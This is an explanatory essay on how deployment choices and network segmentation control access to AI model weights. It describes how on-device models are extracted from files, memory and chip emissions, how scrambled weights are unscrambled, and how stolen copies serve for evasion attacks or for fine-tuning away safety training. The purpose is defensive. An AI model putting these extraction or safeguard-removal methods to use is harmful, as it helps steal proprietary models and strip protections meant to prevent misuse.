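# Network segmentation and cloud versus edge deployment as controls on who can reach an AI model

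## Who can reach a model, and what each kind of access allows

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Running the trained model to get an output from an input is called inference. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run inference at will, while a customer of an online service can use the same model without ever seeing the weights. An attacker with only a customer's access can do far less than one with a copy of the file. The provider largely determines which kind of access an attacker gets by how it segments its network and whether it deploys the model in the cloud or on edge devices.

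One decision is where to run the model. The provider can keep it on servers the provider controls and answer requests over a network (a hosted model), or run it on or near the device that produces the data, on hardware that someone else controls (edge deployment). The other decision is how to divide the network around the model. Network segmentation splits a network into parts and allows only listed connections between them.

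Suppose a firm has sold factories 10,000 inspection cameras that photograph parts on the production line and flag defects. The firm owns the model that does the flagging. The model has 8 billion parameters, or weights, and at two bytes per parameter the file is 16 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap memory stick. At least two people would want access to it: a competitor who would rather copy a model than train one, and a parts supplier who wants to know which scratches the cameras miss.

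### Where the weights are while a model runs

A model that is answering requests exists in several copies. A storage system called the weight store holds the file of weights on disk. When an inference node (a server that answers requests) starts up, it reads the file into its ordinary memory, then copies the weights to the memory of an accelerator, the graphics processor or similar chip that does the arithmetic. Encryption protects the file on disk, but an ordinary accelerator computes on unencrypted numbers, so a readable copy stays in memory for as long as the service runs. An intruder with administrator rights on the node can try to take that copy instead of the encrypted file.

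Attackers can also reach a model through unplanned copies of its weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways to steal weights, one of which is to find an additional, less secure copy. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, said that some developers' weights were still on researchers' laptops, and expected companies to move them back into data centres. RAND treats gathering up stray copies as a precondition for many other controls, since developers can't monitor copies they have lost track of.

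The file deserves this attention because training a model costs far more than running it, and a thief pays only to run it. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and puts inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The thief also needs the architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, but RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights.

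### Queries, partial knowledge, and the weights

Security researchers commonly sort attackers by what they know. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses attacker knowledge as one of the categories in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In a NIST presentation, Apostol Vassilev divides this knowledge into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Black-box access is query access, which lets the attacker send inputs and see outputs. White-box access is access to the model's weights, and grey-box access is anything in between.

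An attacker who can only send queries to a model can still attack it. The American non-profit MITRE maintains *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them. Its entry on query access, *AI Model Inference API Access*, lists uses that include identifying the family of models a service runs on, testing an attack, and submitting an input that the model gets wrong. Many products run on the same few large models, so an attacker who finds a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) through one product can use it on another. An attacker can also collect a model's answers over time and train an imitation on them, as the ATLAS entry *Extract AI Model* describes.

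People can sometimes reach a model without an account. MITRE's *AI Model Access* also includes indirect use through a product and access to the physical place where the data is collected. A worker who places parts under the firm's camera and watches the reject light can query the model, though slowly, and the firm can't revoke that access by cancelling a password.

A provider has much more control when users reach the model over a network. It can make users prove who they are and log every input and output, as MITRE recommends. It can also cap the number and rate of queries and return less detailed answers, two further ATLAS defences listed in PromptRiskDB's *Deployment AI Mitigations*, a mirror of the catalogue. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can patch or withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with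 the position of developers who have published their weights.

A cap on queries can greatly slow an attacker. Suppose the supplier wants to change the look of a scratched part so that the model passes it. The efficient method uses a gradient, which measures how much the model's defect score s changes when each pixel value in the image changes slightly. An attacker with only query access must estimate the gradient. The crudest way is to raise one value of the image x by a small amount ε, query the model again, compute (s(x + ε) − s(x)) / ε, and repeat for each value. A one-megapixel colour image has three million values, so estimating one gradient takes about three million queries, or 35 days at one query per second. Better methods need far fewer queries, but they also tend to leave long runs of near-identical images in the log. If the service returns only "pass" or "fail", most of these small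 changes don't change the result.

Partial knowledge of a model makes it easier to attack. A textbook from eCampusOntario defines a grey-box attacker as one who knows something about the training data, its distribution or some of the system's settings. Such attackers typically use what they know to build a proxy of the model. MITRE observes that organisations often train a public architecture on their own data, so an attacker who learns which architecture was used can train a realistic proxy, compute gradients on it in private, and query the real model only with attacks that worked on the proxy. The provider can still log and limit those queries, but it cannot revoke the knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which extends RAND's work on model weights to technical know-how, notes that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of that know-how.

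Once an attacker has the model's weights, none of the provider's controls apply. The attacker has the architecture, the parameters and the list of categories, and can rehearse the attack offline. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access* points out that this is hard to detect. The gradient that took three million queries to estimate now takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. The supplier can try a million altered scratches over a weekend and bring only the one that works to the factory.

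A holder of the weights can also retrain the model. Chatbot developers train their models to decline harmful requests, but fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) undoes this. The UK AI Security Institute found that it can be done in minutes with a few dozen examples, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). Researchers have tried to make models resist such fine-tuning, but the second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) records that fewer than 100 examples reverse that resistance. The best result among these sources comes from an experiment described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of the data before training. The model was then over ten times more resistant to learning that material through fine-tuning than models with safeguards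 added after training.

That makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it. A model that learns well from its prompt can also regain knowledge removed after training if the prompt supplies it, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes. *Open Technical Problems* concludes that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data. Theft can also endanger other models, because attackers may use one model's weights to find flaws in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The safeguards hardly matter for the camera firm, because a defect detector has no harmful requests to decline. The firm's risk is that a competitor could steal the model, fine-tune it on its own parts and sell it.

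*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that keeping weights private does not fix the real weakness. Researchers broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, with ten examples and less than $0.20, using OpenAI's online fine-tuning service. The experiment shows that fine-tuning access allows much more than query access, and providers should not treat the two as the same. But OpenAI could still inspect the examples, refuse the job, or delete the altered model, and a provider loses those controls once someone else has a copy of the weights.

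### How much control each placement leaves

The provider keeps the most control when the model runs in its own cloud, on servers it owns or rents. It decides who can use the model, what to record and when to stop serving it. This control doesn't guarantee security, because a commercial service has to be online, and RAND did not believe in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

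When a model is deployed at a customer's site, the customer runs it on its own machines. The customer's administrators can open the server, read the disk and copy the memory. The provider's remaining powers are mostly contractual. It can ask for logs, send auditors or withhold updates, but when the contract ends it has no sure way to confirm that every copy has been deleted.

Putting the model on the device gives more people a chance to steal it. If the camera firm ships its weights in every unit, 10,000 copies will be in buildings it doesn't control. A buyer with tools and time may be able to extract the weights from one camera, and a competitor needs only one copy. The firm can disable a stolen camera that still connects to its servers, but it cannot disable weights that have been copied off the device.

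Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't revoke access to them, and RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications policy agency, finds that use and misuse are harder to monitor when weights are released than when people reach the model through an online interface. It adds that how well legal take-down requests work depends on the model's size, because large models tend to run in commercial data centres that a court or rights-holder can find. A 16-gigabyte model fits on a single graphics card in an office, where it is harder to find.

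A model can also be published against its provider's will. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. A firm that starts in the cloud can move its model onto devices later, but it cannot count on getting those copies back.

### Addresses, ports, firewalls and segments

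Whether a model runs in the cloud or on edge devices determines who has access to its weights from the start, while network segmentation determines how hard it is for everyone else to gain that access.

A network address is a number that identifies a machine on a network. A port is a second number that identifies a program on that machine. Web servers conventionally accept encrypted connections on port 443, and a storage service on the same machine would use a different port. A firewall is a device or program that checks the source address, destination address and port of each attempted connection against a list of rules, then allows or blocks it. Machines that share a firewalled boundary form a segment. Traffic coming into a segment is ingress, and traffic going out is egress. Egress matters as well as ingress because a thief who gets into a segment still has to get the stolen data out.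 Under a default-deny rule set, the firewall blocks every connection that nobody has expressly allowed.

If the camera firm hosts its model, three rules provide most of the protection. Cameras may connect to a gateway, the single service through which all requests must pass. The gateway may connect to the inference nodes, and the inference nodes may connect to the weight store. No rule lets a camera connect to the store, so someone with a camera's password can query the model about parts but has no network path to the weight file. An intruder who takes over the gateway can connect to the nodes but not directly to the store. On an undivided network, an intruder on any machine, even a receptionist's laptop, could try to connect to the weight store directly.

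### Established advice, and RAND's five levels

ATLAS lists placement as mitigation AML.M0017, "AI Model Distribution Methods", which dates from April 2023. MITRE warns there that "Deploying AI models to edge devices can increase the attack surface of the system" (the attack surface is everything an attacker can touch) and advises providers to consider serving models from the cloud to reduce the adversary's access. The advice also covers preprocessing, the cropping and scaling done before the model receives an image, because doing this in the cloud keeps a grey-box attacker from studying it. PromptRiskDB's *Full AI Model Access* shows AML.M0017 as one of only two mitigations that ATLAS offers against white-box access. However, MITRE only advises providers to "consider" these measures and doesn't estimate how much they reduce the risk.

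In *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, the US National Security Agency and allied agencies advise organisations to protect the boundaries between their general IT environment and the AI system, and to look for blind spots in that protection. NIST has since addressed the data centre as a whole in a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which was published in July and closed for comment on 25 September. The draft covers access, management, computation and storage, and describes security as a duty shared by operators, tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on operators, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*.

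The protection a model needs depends on who might attack it. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted defences into five Security Levels by the attacker each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists; experienced hackers firing at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets |
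| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The top such institutions in their top-priority operations | The most capable states, on a handful of targets |

The levels are cumulative, and separation gets stricter at higher levels. At SL2 an organisation keeps guests off its work network, at SL4 it isolates weight storage, and at SL5 it keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except where production use requires one. RAND says a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart the kind of attacker that level addresses, but that one could only "plausibly" claim this for SL5. It also judged SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. A first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*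 has since appeared. The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

RAND wrote the scale for frontier models, whose weights run to terabytes, and it expects that size to make theft easier to notice. The camera firm's weights are only 16 gigabytes, so their size would not help in this way. Theft by a competitor would still count as industrial espionage, which puts the firm's target at SL3. The SL3 measures include a data centre that is guarded or locked at all times, a condition that a camera on a customer's production line cannot meet.

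## What can be taken from a model that runs on a device

Someone who buys one of the firm's inspection cameras can take it apart, read its storage, take over its operating system and hold a probe against its chips, all without the firm seeing it. Most research on what such a person can extract has used phone apps, because researchers can download thousands of them. A factory camera's software isn't in an app store, so a thief would normally have to get a unit first, but the ways to extract the model are much the same.

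### Models stored as plain files

An Android app arrives as a compressed package that anyone can unpack. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, collected 46,753 apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and searched them for models. Their program looked for machine-learning software by keyword, then picked out likely model files by name, location and size. To tell whether a file was encrypted, it measured the file's entropy, or how unpredictable its bytes are, on a scale from 0 to 8. Encrypted files score very close to 8 because they resemble random noise. Unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and the researchers set the cut-off for encryption at 7.99.

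The study found 1,468 apps that contained models. In 602 of these (41%), the models were unencrypted, so a thief could get them just by downloading the app. Counted by file, 4,254 of 6,522 models had no protection, which is 65%, although the paper prints 77%. Only 26% of the Google Play apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on the Chinese store 360 Mobile Assistant. Part of the difference may come from suppliers, since many Chinese apps used face-recognition software from SenseTime, and more than 79% of the apps using that software had encrypted models. The search program missed 30 of 219 test apps known to contain models, so the real number of apps with models was probably higher.

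Those figures are about six years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the count on the same scale. The newest large study, *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), covers Apple's own software instead of an app store. It gathered 1,137 models and loose weight files that Apple ships inside its operating systems for jobs such as sorting text messages and predicting battery use. Most came from system images that Apple distributes publicly. The study found readable parameters in 368 of them, or 32%.

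This percentage is less exact than it looks, because the sample includes many copies of the same model. Apple often ships identical files for the iPhone and the iPad. The test for readable weights was also lenient. It checked whether a sample of bytes from each weight file made plausible numbers, and for 43 of the 281 files that passed, every number in the sample was the same. Without those 43, the readable weight files total 177 mebibytes instead of 370. The researchers sent Apple three reports, one about a crash and two about leaks of internal labels and file paths, and Apple declined all three as not crossing a security boundary. None of the reports was about the readable weights.

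A thief can't always use a readable file straight away. Apple compiles its models into an undocumented format, so Agyemang and colleagues had to write a converter, which turned 155 of 855 compiled models into files that standard tools could load and run. Some other developers compile a model into the program itself, leaving no separate model file to find. *NeuroDeX* (2025) presents a tool for decompiling such programs. Unusual formats therefore slow a thief down, but once someone has shared a converter, other thieves can reuse it.

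### Models decrypted in memory

An app must be able to decrypt its model without its developer's help, so an attacker who controls the device can wait for the decrypted copy to appear in memory, as an intruder on a server can.

Sun and colleagues tried to extract models from running apps with Frida, a common tool for inserting code into a running program. Their usual method was to copy a block of memory just before the app released it, then check it for signs of a model, such as the names of network layers. They also checked whether the block was the same size as the encrypted model file. They tried 82 apps but could get the model to run in only 29, partly because many were loan or banking apps that required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29 (62%, though the paper prints 66%). Because many apps use the same purchased models, the 18 extractions affected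 347 apps.

The 62% is not an estimate for encrypted apps in general, because the researchers chose most of the 82 for their popularity and variety and had no results for the apps they failed to operate. A local attacker with a bank account would have got into more of those apps. But encryption did stop some attempts, since the researchers' deliberately simple tool failed on 11 of the 29 models.

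Sun and colleagues got past additional encryption in three apps, because each app had to undo its own protection in order to work. One app encrypted both its model and the code that decrypted it. Another encrypted its models one by one, packed them into an archive and encrypted the archive. The third, a malware detector, left its model readable but encrypted the list of more than a thousand features that the model takes as input, on the theory that nobody could use the model without the list.

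A thief may not need to understand how the app prepares the model's inputs. DeMistify, a later tool, extracts models and writes scripts that run them through the app's own code, which also gets round licence checks. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of this research, reports that DeMistify reused models from 1,250 of 1,511 apps (83%). This differs a little from copying the model file, because the thief may still depend on parts of the original app. A competitor would have to replace those parts to sell a product, but someone who only wants to study the model's answers would not.

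Language models on phones are vulnerable to the same method. *TZ-LLM* (2025) points out that phone owners can remove the operating system's restrictions, and that an app that only encrypts its model file still leaves readable parameters in memory. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies whose models had leaked. Five replied, and two of those said they had no practical way to protect their models. One was waiting for hardware that could protect them.

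### Scrambled weights

Obfuscation changes a model's form to make it harder to understand or reuse, while the device can still run it. The simplest version removes descriptive names from the file, but a thief can still run the model. More ambitious schemes scramble the weights. They rely on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose memory the device's owner is not meant to be able to read. This area is too slow to run a whole language model, so the ordinary graphics chip does the heavy arithmetic but receives only scrambled weights.

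In most layers of a language model, the main operation multiplies an input matrix X by a weight matrix W. A simple scheme sends the graphics chip W̃ = WΠD instead of W, where Π shuffles the columns and D multiplies each column by a secret number. The chip computes XW̃ and returns the result. The protected area then divides out the secret numbers and puts the columns back in order:

XW = (XW̃)D⁻¹Π⁻¹

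These last steps need little computing, so the graphics chip does nearly all the computation without receiving the real weights. Other schemes add to W a secret matrix whose effect the protected area can easily subtract afterwards.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness common to several of these schemes. Multiplying a column of W by a secret number doesn't change the column's direction. If the column is (3, 4) and the multiplier is 5, the graphics chip receives (15, 20), which points the same way. If the owner built the model by fine-tuning a public one, the column will also point in nearly the same direction as the matching column of the public model. An attacker can therefore compare directions to match the columns and undo the shuffle. Adding a secret matrix doesn't hide enough either, because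 the versions that are efficient to compute change only a few entries of W or affect only a small set of directions.

Many schemes change their secret numbers every few rounds as a defense, but each change gives the attacker another scrambled version of the same weights to compare. The attacker then fine-tunes the partly recovered model on examples collected by querying the original, typically less than 1% as many as the original was trained on. This produces an imitation with the same structure and similar accuracy. Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on a text model, an image model and two small language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. It worked against ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO, three schemes that appeared at leading conferences in 2025.

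The same researchers propose a stronger scheme that also mixes columns with one another. Against it, their attack did no better on average than an attacker working from queries alone. But they tested only their existing attack, without adapting it to the new defence. Several earlier schemes also looked safe until someone designed an attack for them, so a firm shouldn't rely on this one yet. The camera firm's exposure would depend partly on whether it fine-tuned a public model or trained its own from scratch, because this attack starts by comparing the scrambled columns with the public model they came from.

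### Signals from the chip

A chip's electrical activity and the electromagnetic field around it change with the calculation it is doing. An attacker who measures these changes, or the time a calculation takes, is using a side channel, a source of information that the designers didn't intend to provide. Side channels matter mainly when the attacker can't use an easier method, for example because the model never appears in memory that the attacker can read.

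In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices that would suit an inspection camera. They removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral Dev Board, which carries the chip, so that a probe could sit close to the chip's surface. They scanned the chip for the spot with the strongest signal, then recorded the electromagnetic field there while the chip ran a model.

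The researchers then worked out the model one layer at a time. The first layer had 5,530 possible configurations. They ran the candidates on the board, recorded the signal from each, and chose the one whose signal correlated best with the recording of the target model. They then repeated the process for each later layer. Each layer took about three hours. At that rate, the smallest network they tested, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days, and the largest, with 242 layers, about a month.

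This method recovered the network's structure and settings, known as hyperparameters. They include the type of each layer, its number of nodes or filters, the filter size, how far a filter moves at each step, and the function applied to the result. Across 18 vision models, the average accuracy was 99.91%, and the errors were small. In one model, the researchers inferred 963 nodes in a layer that had 965.

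TPUXtract did not recover any weights. In one example, it correctly identified a first layer with eight filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels. On an image with three colour channels, this layer has 8 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 216 weights, all still unknown to the thief. *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, an announcement by the researchers' university, NC State, says that the technique could "recreate" a model with 99.91% accuracy, which a reader could easily take to mean a working copy. A competitor with only the structure would still have to collect training images and train the network. Knowing the structure might save some experiments, but many firms use a published design anyway.

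The attacker must also be able to load other models onto the same chip and, for some networks, must set selected weights in the target model to zero. Kurian and colleagues left open how an attacker would do that on this board. They also couldn't tell from the signal which earlier layers feed into a layer that joins several outputs, so they assumed the attacker would guess correctly. Of the 18 models, 17 have branching structures where this problem can arise. The researchers reported the weakness to Google, according to NC State.

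Other researchers have recovered weights from edge hardware, so the Edge TPU result doesn't show that weights are safe from physical attack on edge devices in general. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) used electromagnetic measurements to extract parameters of real-world image networks from edge graphics processors. The method exploits partial sums, the intermediate totals that a chip computes while applying a filter. An attacker can guess a weight, predict how the signal should vary if the guess is right, and compare the prediction with the measurements. Kurian and colleagues also list an earlier cold boot attack, which recovered weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2 by reading memory after the power went off but before its contents faded.

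Attacks that use side channels or traffic inside a device are much harder to repeat than copying a file. Nayan, Guo and colleagues (2024) list 14 of them in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", a type of survey). Only three had public code, and the team could reproduce two of those. They also list four attacks on app files and memory, of which three had public code, and they reproduced all three. Published methods sometimes performed worse on real models than the original papers had reported. An attacker with a probe, an oscilloscope and several weeks might succeed, but would probably look for a readable copy of the model first.

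Signals from a device can also reveal a model's inputs. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues recovered them from electromagnetic measurements on the Coral Edge TPU. In the camera firm's case, the inputs would be pictures of the customer's parts, so the customer would have more reason to worry than the firm.

### Fooling a model with its own copy

A copy of the camera firm's model would let the parts supplier practise getting scratched parts past inspection.

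Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025), in *Breaking SafetyCore*, did something similar with a Google service for Android phones. SafetyCore checks images for nudity on the phone itself, so that private pictures don't have to go to a server, and the messaging app then blurs the ones it flags. The researchers found the model on a Pixel 6 as an unencrypted file, which they recognised by a standard label near its beginning. Google had stored the weights as 8-bit whole numbers to save space, a process called quantisation. Attack tools that use gradients can't work directly with such numbers, so the researchers first converted them back:

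w ≈ s(q − z)

Here q is the stored whole number, and s and z are a scale and an offset kept in the same file. For instance, with s = 0.02 and z = 10, a stored value of 60 becomes a weight of 1.0. The result only approximates the original weight, but the researchers saw no significant difference between the rebuilt model and the one on the phone.

The researchers then had to work out what the model's outputs meant. The model takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns four scores, and explicit images pushed some of the scores above 0.5. Knowing this, the researchers could use the gradient to alter an image in many small steps that moved the scores in the direction they wanted, either to get an explicit image past the filter or to make the filter blur a harmless one. They work at Skyld AI, which may have a commercial interest in showing that such models need protection, but they describe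 the method in enough detail for others to check it.

Full access makes this kind of attack far more effective. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* reports that attacks on on-device models succeeded 89% of the time with access to the weights, against 10% without it. *Investigating White Box Attacks for On Device Models* reports that, with that access, the changes to the input could also be a hundred times smaller. For the supplier, that could mean a faint mark on a part that an inspector would overlook, instead of a visibly odd pattern.

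Even crude tricks become more useful when an attacker can test them offline. Agyemang and colleagues ran altered text messages through Apple's message-sorting models on their own computers. In a small test of the Indian-English model, inserting invisible zero-width spaces changed the result for 13 of 20 messages. The copies of that model on different Apple systems were identical and gave the same outputs for the same altered messages, so an attacker who finds a trick that works on one copy can expect it to work on all of them. The same applies across companies that buy a model from the same supplier. Sun and colleagues found one model for liveness detection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a real person and not a photograph, in 81 apps.

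An attack developed on one model can also work on a similar one. *NeuroDeX* describes earlier work in which researchers compared models in Android apps with public models on TensorFlow Hub, an online library, and used the similarities to build grey-box attacks. An attacker could likewise use a model taken from a device to attack a related model on a server, although none of the experiments described here tested that. If the camera firm put a small model in its cameras and hosted a larger one trained on the same images, a thief could develop attacks on the small model and use them against the hosted one. The firm could measure this risk by creating images that fool the camera's model and counting how many also fool the hosted one.

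### How much a stolen model is worth

Many models on devices are not worth extracting. Sun and colleagues individually describe extracted models of between 60 kilobytes and 20 megabytes, some of which only apply filters to faces or photographs. Other models are already public. Google's Gemma 4 family includes openly released language models meant for phones, so nobody needs to break into a phone to get them. A survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that many attacks on phone models depend on strong assumptions about how developers deploy the models. One company told Sun and colleagues that it expected malicious users might eventually get some of its model data, but not in a form they could put to practical use.

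That company may be right about its own product, but some device models are expensive to replace. Sun and colleagues report that a licence to use one supplier's face-recognition software offline, on any number of devices, cost $50,000 to $200,000 a year. They estimate that developing a model would cost $772,040, of which $725,000 is a year's pay for five engineers. This estimate is based on an assumed team, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a simple face filter. There is also some evidence that companies avoid paying when they can. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases of different app companies using the same model licence, including one that 12 companies shared, and suspected that many of these uses were illegal.

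Resale value is also a poor guide to what a thief could gain from a model used for security. Liveness detection appeared in 872 of the 1,468 apps with models, and more than 100 of the apps used on-device models for banking or loans. A thief with no use for a liveness model as a product might still gain a great deal by learning how to get past it.

A thief might want the camera firm's model to resell it or to learn how to evade it. The model is 800 times larger than the largest on Sun and colleagues' list, but at 100 megabytes per second the file takes less than three minutes to copy. The first thief also does most of the work of finding a way in, and can then pass on the weights or the method.

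The firm should still encrypt the file, because otherwise anyone who removes the camera's storage can read it. With encryption, a thief has to take control of a running camera. Some thieves won't manage that, but the firm should expect a competitor with a capable engineer to succeed. The firm could also add a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies a model's owner. *THEMIS* (2025) describes a way to watermark models already on devices. A watermark can't prevent copying, and it helps only if the firm can examine the competitor's product.

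Keeping the model on a server closes all of these routes to the weights, but an app can still leave the server open to outsiders. *LM-Scout* (2025) examined 181 Android apps that use language models and found that 127 did not properly protect those models from use by outsiders. In many cases, the researchers could automatically generate a script that gave an attacker unrestricted access. If the model runs on a server, the attacker can only query it, but the developer pays for the queries.

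## Releasing weights only to verified hardware

A phone app has to carry the key to its own model, so whoever controls the phone can get the key and the model. A provider can avoid this by sending out encrypted weights and releasing the key only to a machine that proves its hardware and software are ones the provider recognises. This works even if the provider doesn't own the machine.

Suppose a car maker buys the firm's cameras but won't let pictures of its parts leave the building. The firm could put the model on one server in the factory and have every camera there query it. But the car maker would own the server, and its administrators could log in, copy the disk and open the case. The firm wants the server to run the model without letting those administrators copy the model.

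Two hardware features are meant to make this possible: a trusted execution environment, in which the model runs, and attestation, which is the hardware's signed evidence of its identity and the software it is running. When the protected program is an AI model, engineers call the combination confidential inference. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists deployment on a customer's premises as one use of confidential inference.

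### One launch, step by step

The firm first encrypts the weights with a secret key and sends the encrypted file to the factory. The key stays in a separate key service that the firm controls. The file can be stored on an ordinary disk, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could keep a copy and wait for the key to leak or the encryption to fail.

The server then starts a small program inside the trusted execution environment. This program only loads the model and answers requests. It contains no secrets, so the car maker can read its code too. As the program starts, the hardware computes a measurement m, a short fingerprint of the code that changes if the code does.

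Next, the program generates a fresh pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and will hand out the public key p. It asks the key service for a challenge c, a random number that the service will accept only once. The hardware puts all three values into a report and signs it with an attestation key a, which the chip's manufacturer vouches for:

report = Signₐ(m, c, p)

The key service now checks the report. It follows a chain of certificates from the attestation key back to the manufacturer to confirm that a genuine chip produced the signature. It looks for the chip and its certificates on revocation lists. It compares c with the challenge it just issued, which stops anyone from reusing an old report. It also compares m with its list of approved programs. If the machine has an accelerator, the service can also require a report from the accelerator.

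If any check fails, the service sends nothing. Otherwise it encrypts k with p and sends the result to the server. An administrator who intercepts this message can't read it, because only the protected program has the matching private key. The program recovers k and decrypts the weights in protected memory.

These checks take little time. Measurements in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) imply that checking a report from Intel's TDX, a trusted execution environment for server processors, takes about 14 milliseconds, excluding the time to produce and send the report.

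The firm must keep the list of approved programs up to date. If it fixes a flaw in the loading program but leaves the old version on the list, the car maker's administrator can start the old version, receive the key and use the flaw to extract the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this attack "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave". The key service must also refuse programs running in debug mode, which lets an outsider watch them.

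A correct measurement proves only that the approved program is running, so someone must also check that the program doesn't leak the weights. Reviewing the source code isn't enough, because whoever compiles it could add code that leaks them. With a reproducible build, the firm and the car maker can each compile the same source and confirm that they get identical files.

The program should also check that the weights are genuine. Microsoft's September 2026 guidance, *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments*, points out that an approved program can still load a poisoned file. In the factory, a parts supplier might bribe a technician to replace the model with one that ignores certain scratches. Microsoft therefore asks for evidence of where each file came from and how it was built, as well as attestation of the machine.

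### Where to keep the key

The easiest place to keep the decryption key is a large cloud company's key service, which may already support attestation. But an attacker who takes over the firm's cloud administrator account could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights without attacking any protected hardware. The cloud company could technically do the same.

The firm could instead run its own key service, which the cloud administrator would not control. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it can be hard to build such a service securely and make it validate attestation correctly. A third design runs the key service inside the trusted execution environment, so the key never leaves protected hardware. According to their guide, RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 effectively require this design. They also require audited and signed code, and a trusted execution environment that resists physical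 attack.

The firm should log every key release, whichever design it chooses. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs to load the weights. The camera firm could do this fairly easily, since a factory server may restart only a few times a year.

### The processor and the accelerator

The processor stops other programs, the operating system and the hypervisor (software that runs several virtual machines on one computer) from reading the protected memory. It also encrypts data on its way to the memory modules and turns off debugging features. Intel's older design, SGX, protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine.

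The accelerator needs its own protection because it is a separate chip with separate memory. Some accelerators, including NVIDIA's H100, have their own trusted execution environment. In one arrangement, the accelerator receives the decryption key and the processor only passes along encrypted data. In the other, a protected program on the processor decrypts the weights, re-encrypts them for the accelerator and sends them on. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design that pairs a protected processor with a protected accelerator and releases the model's key after attestation.

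An accelerator without these features can still be attached to a protected program on the processor, but the weights then travel between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach "is not airtight", and Microsoft warns that a privileged user of the machine may be able to read decrypted weights through an unprotected accelerator path. A buyer should therefore ask whether the protection covers the accelerator, since a product can offer confidential computing on the processor alone.

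The slowdown depends heavily on the hardware. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) found that protection slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and that larger models and longer texts slowed down by almost nothing. The accelerator calculated at nearly full speed, and most of the delay came from moving data between it and the processor. The camera server would receive a new image for every short answer, so it might slow down more than a chatbot does. The firm would have to measure the slowdown on its own model.

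A trusted execution environment has limits even when it works as intended. NVIDIA notes that it doesn't fix bugs in the protected application, and that the machine's operator can always shut the application down. The environment also doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model's behaviour by sending it queries.

### Protecting only part of the network

Small devices seldom have a protected accelerator. They may have a trusted execution environment on the main processor, but running a whole neural network there can make it up to 50 times slower, according to *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2024). Many researchers have therefore proposed splitting the network, so that the trusted environment runs the layers or weights that seem most sensitive and an ordinary graphics chip runs the rest. The device's owner can read the part that runs on the graphics chip.

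Some designs hide the first layers, others hide the last or middle layers, and others hide the weights with the largest values. Their designers hoped that an attacker without the hidden part would do little better than someone with only query access.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by attacking several such designs. They assumed that the owner had built the model by fine-tuning a public one, which is common. The attacker copied the exposed weights from the device, filled the gaps with the corresponding weights from the public model, and then trained the result on a modest number of the device's answers. The designs were much less safe than their designers had believed. Hiding more layers helped but slowed the model, and the best compromise varied by model and dataset, so a firm could not just copy a split that had worked for someone else.

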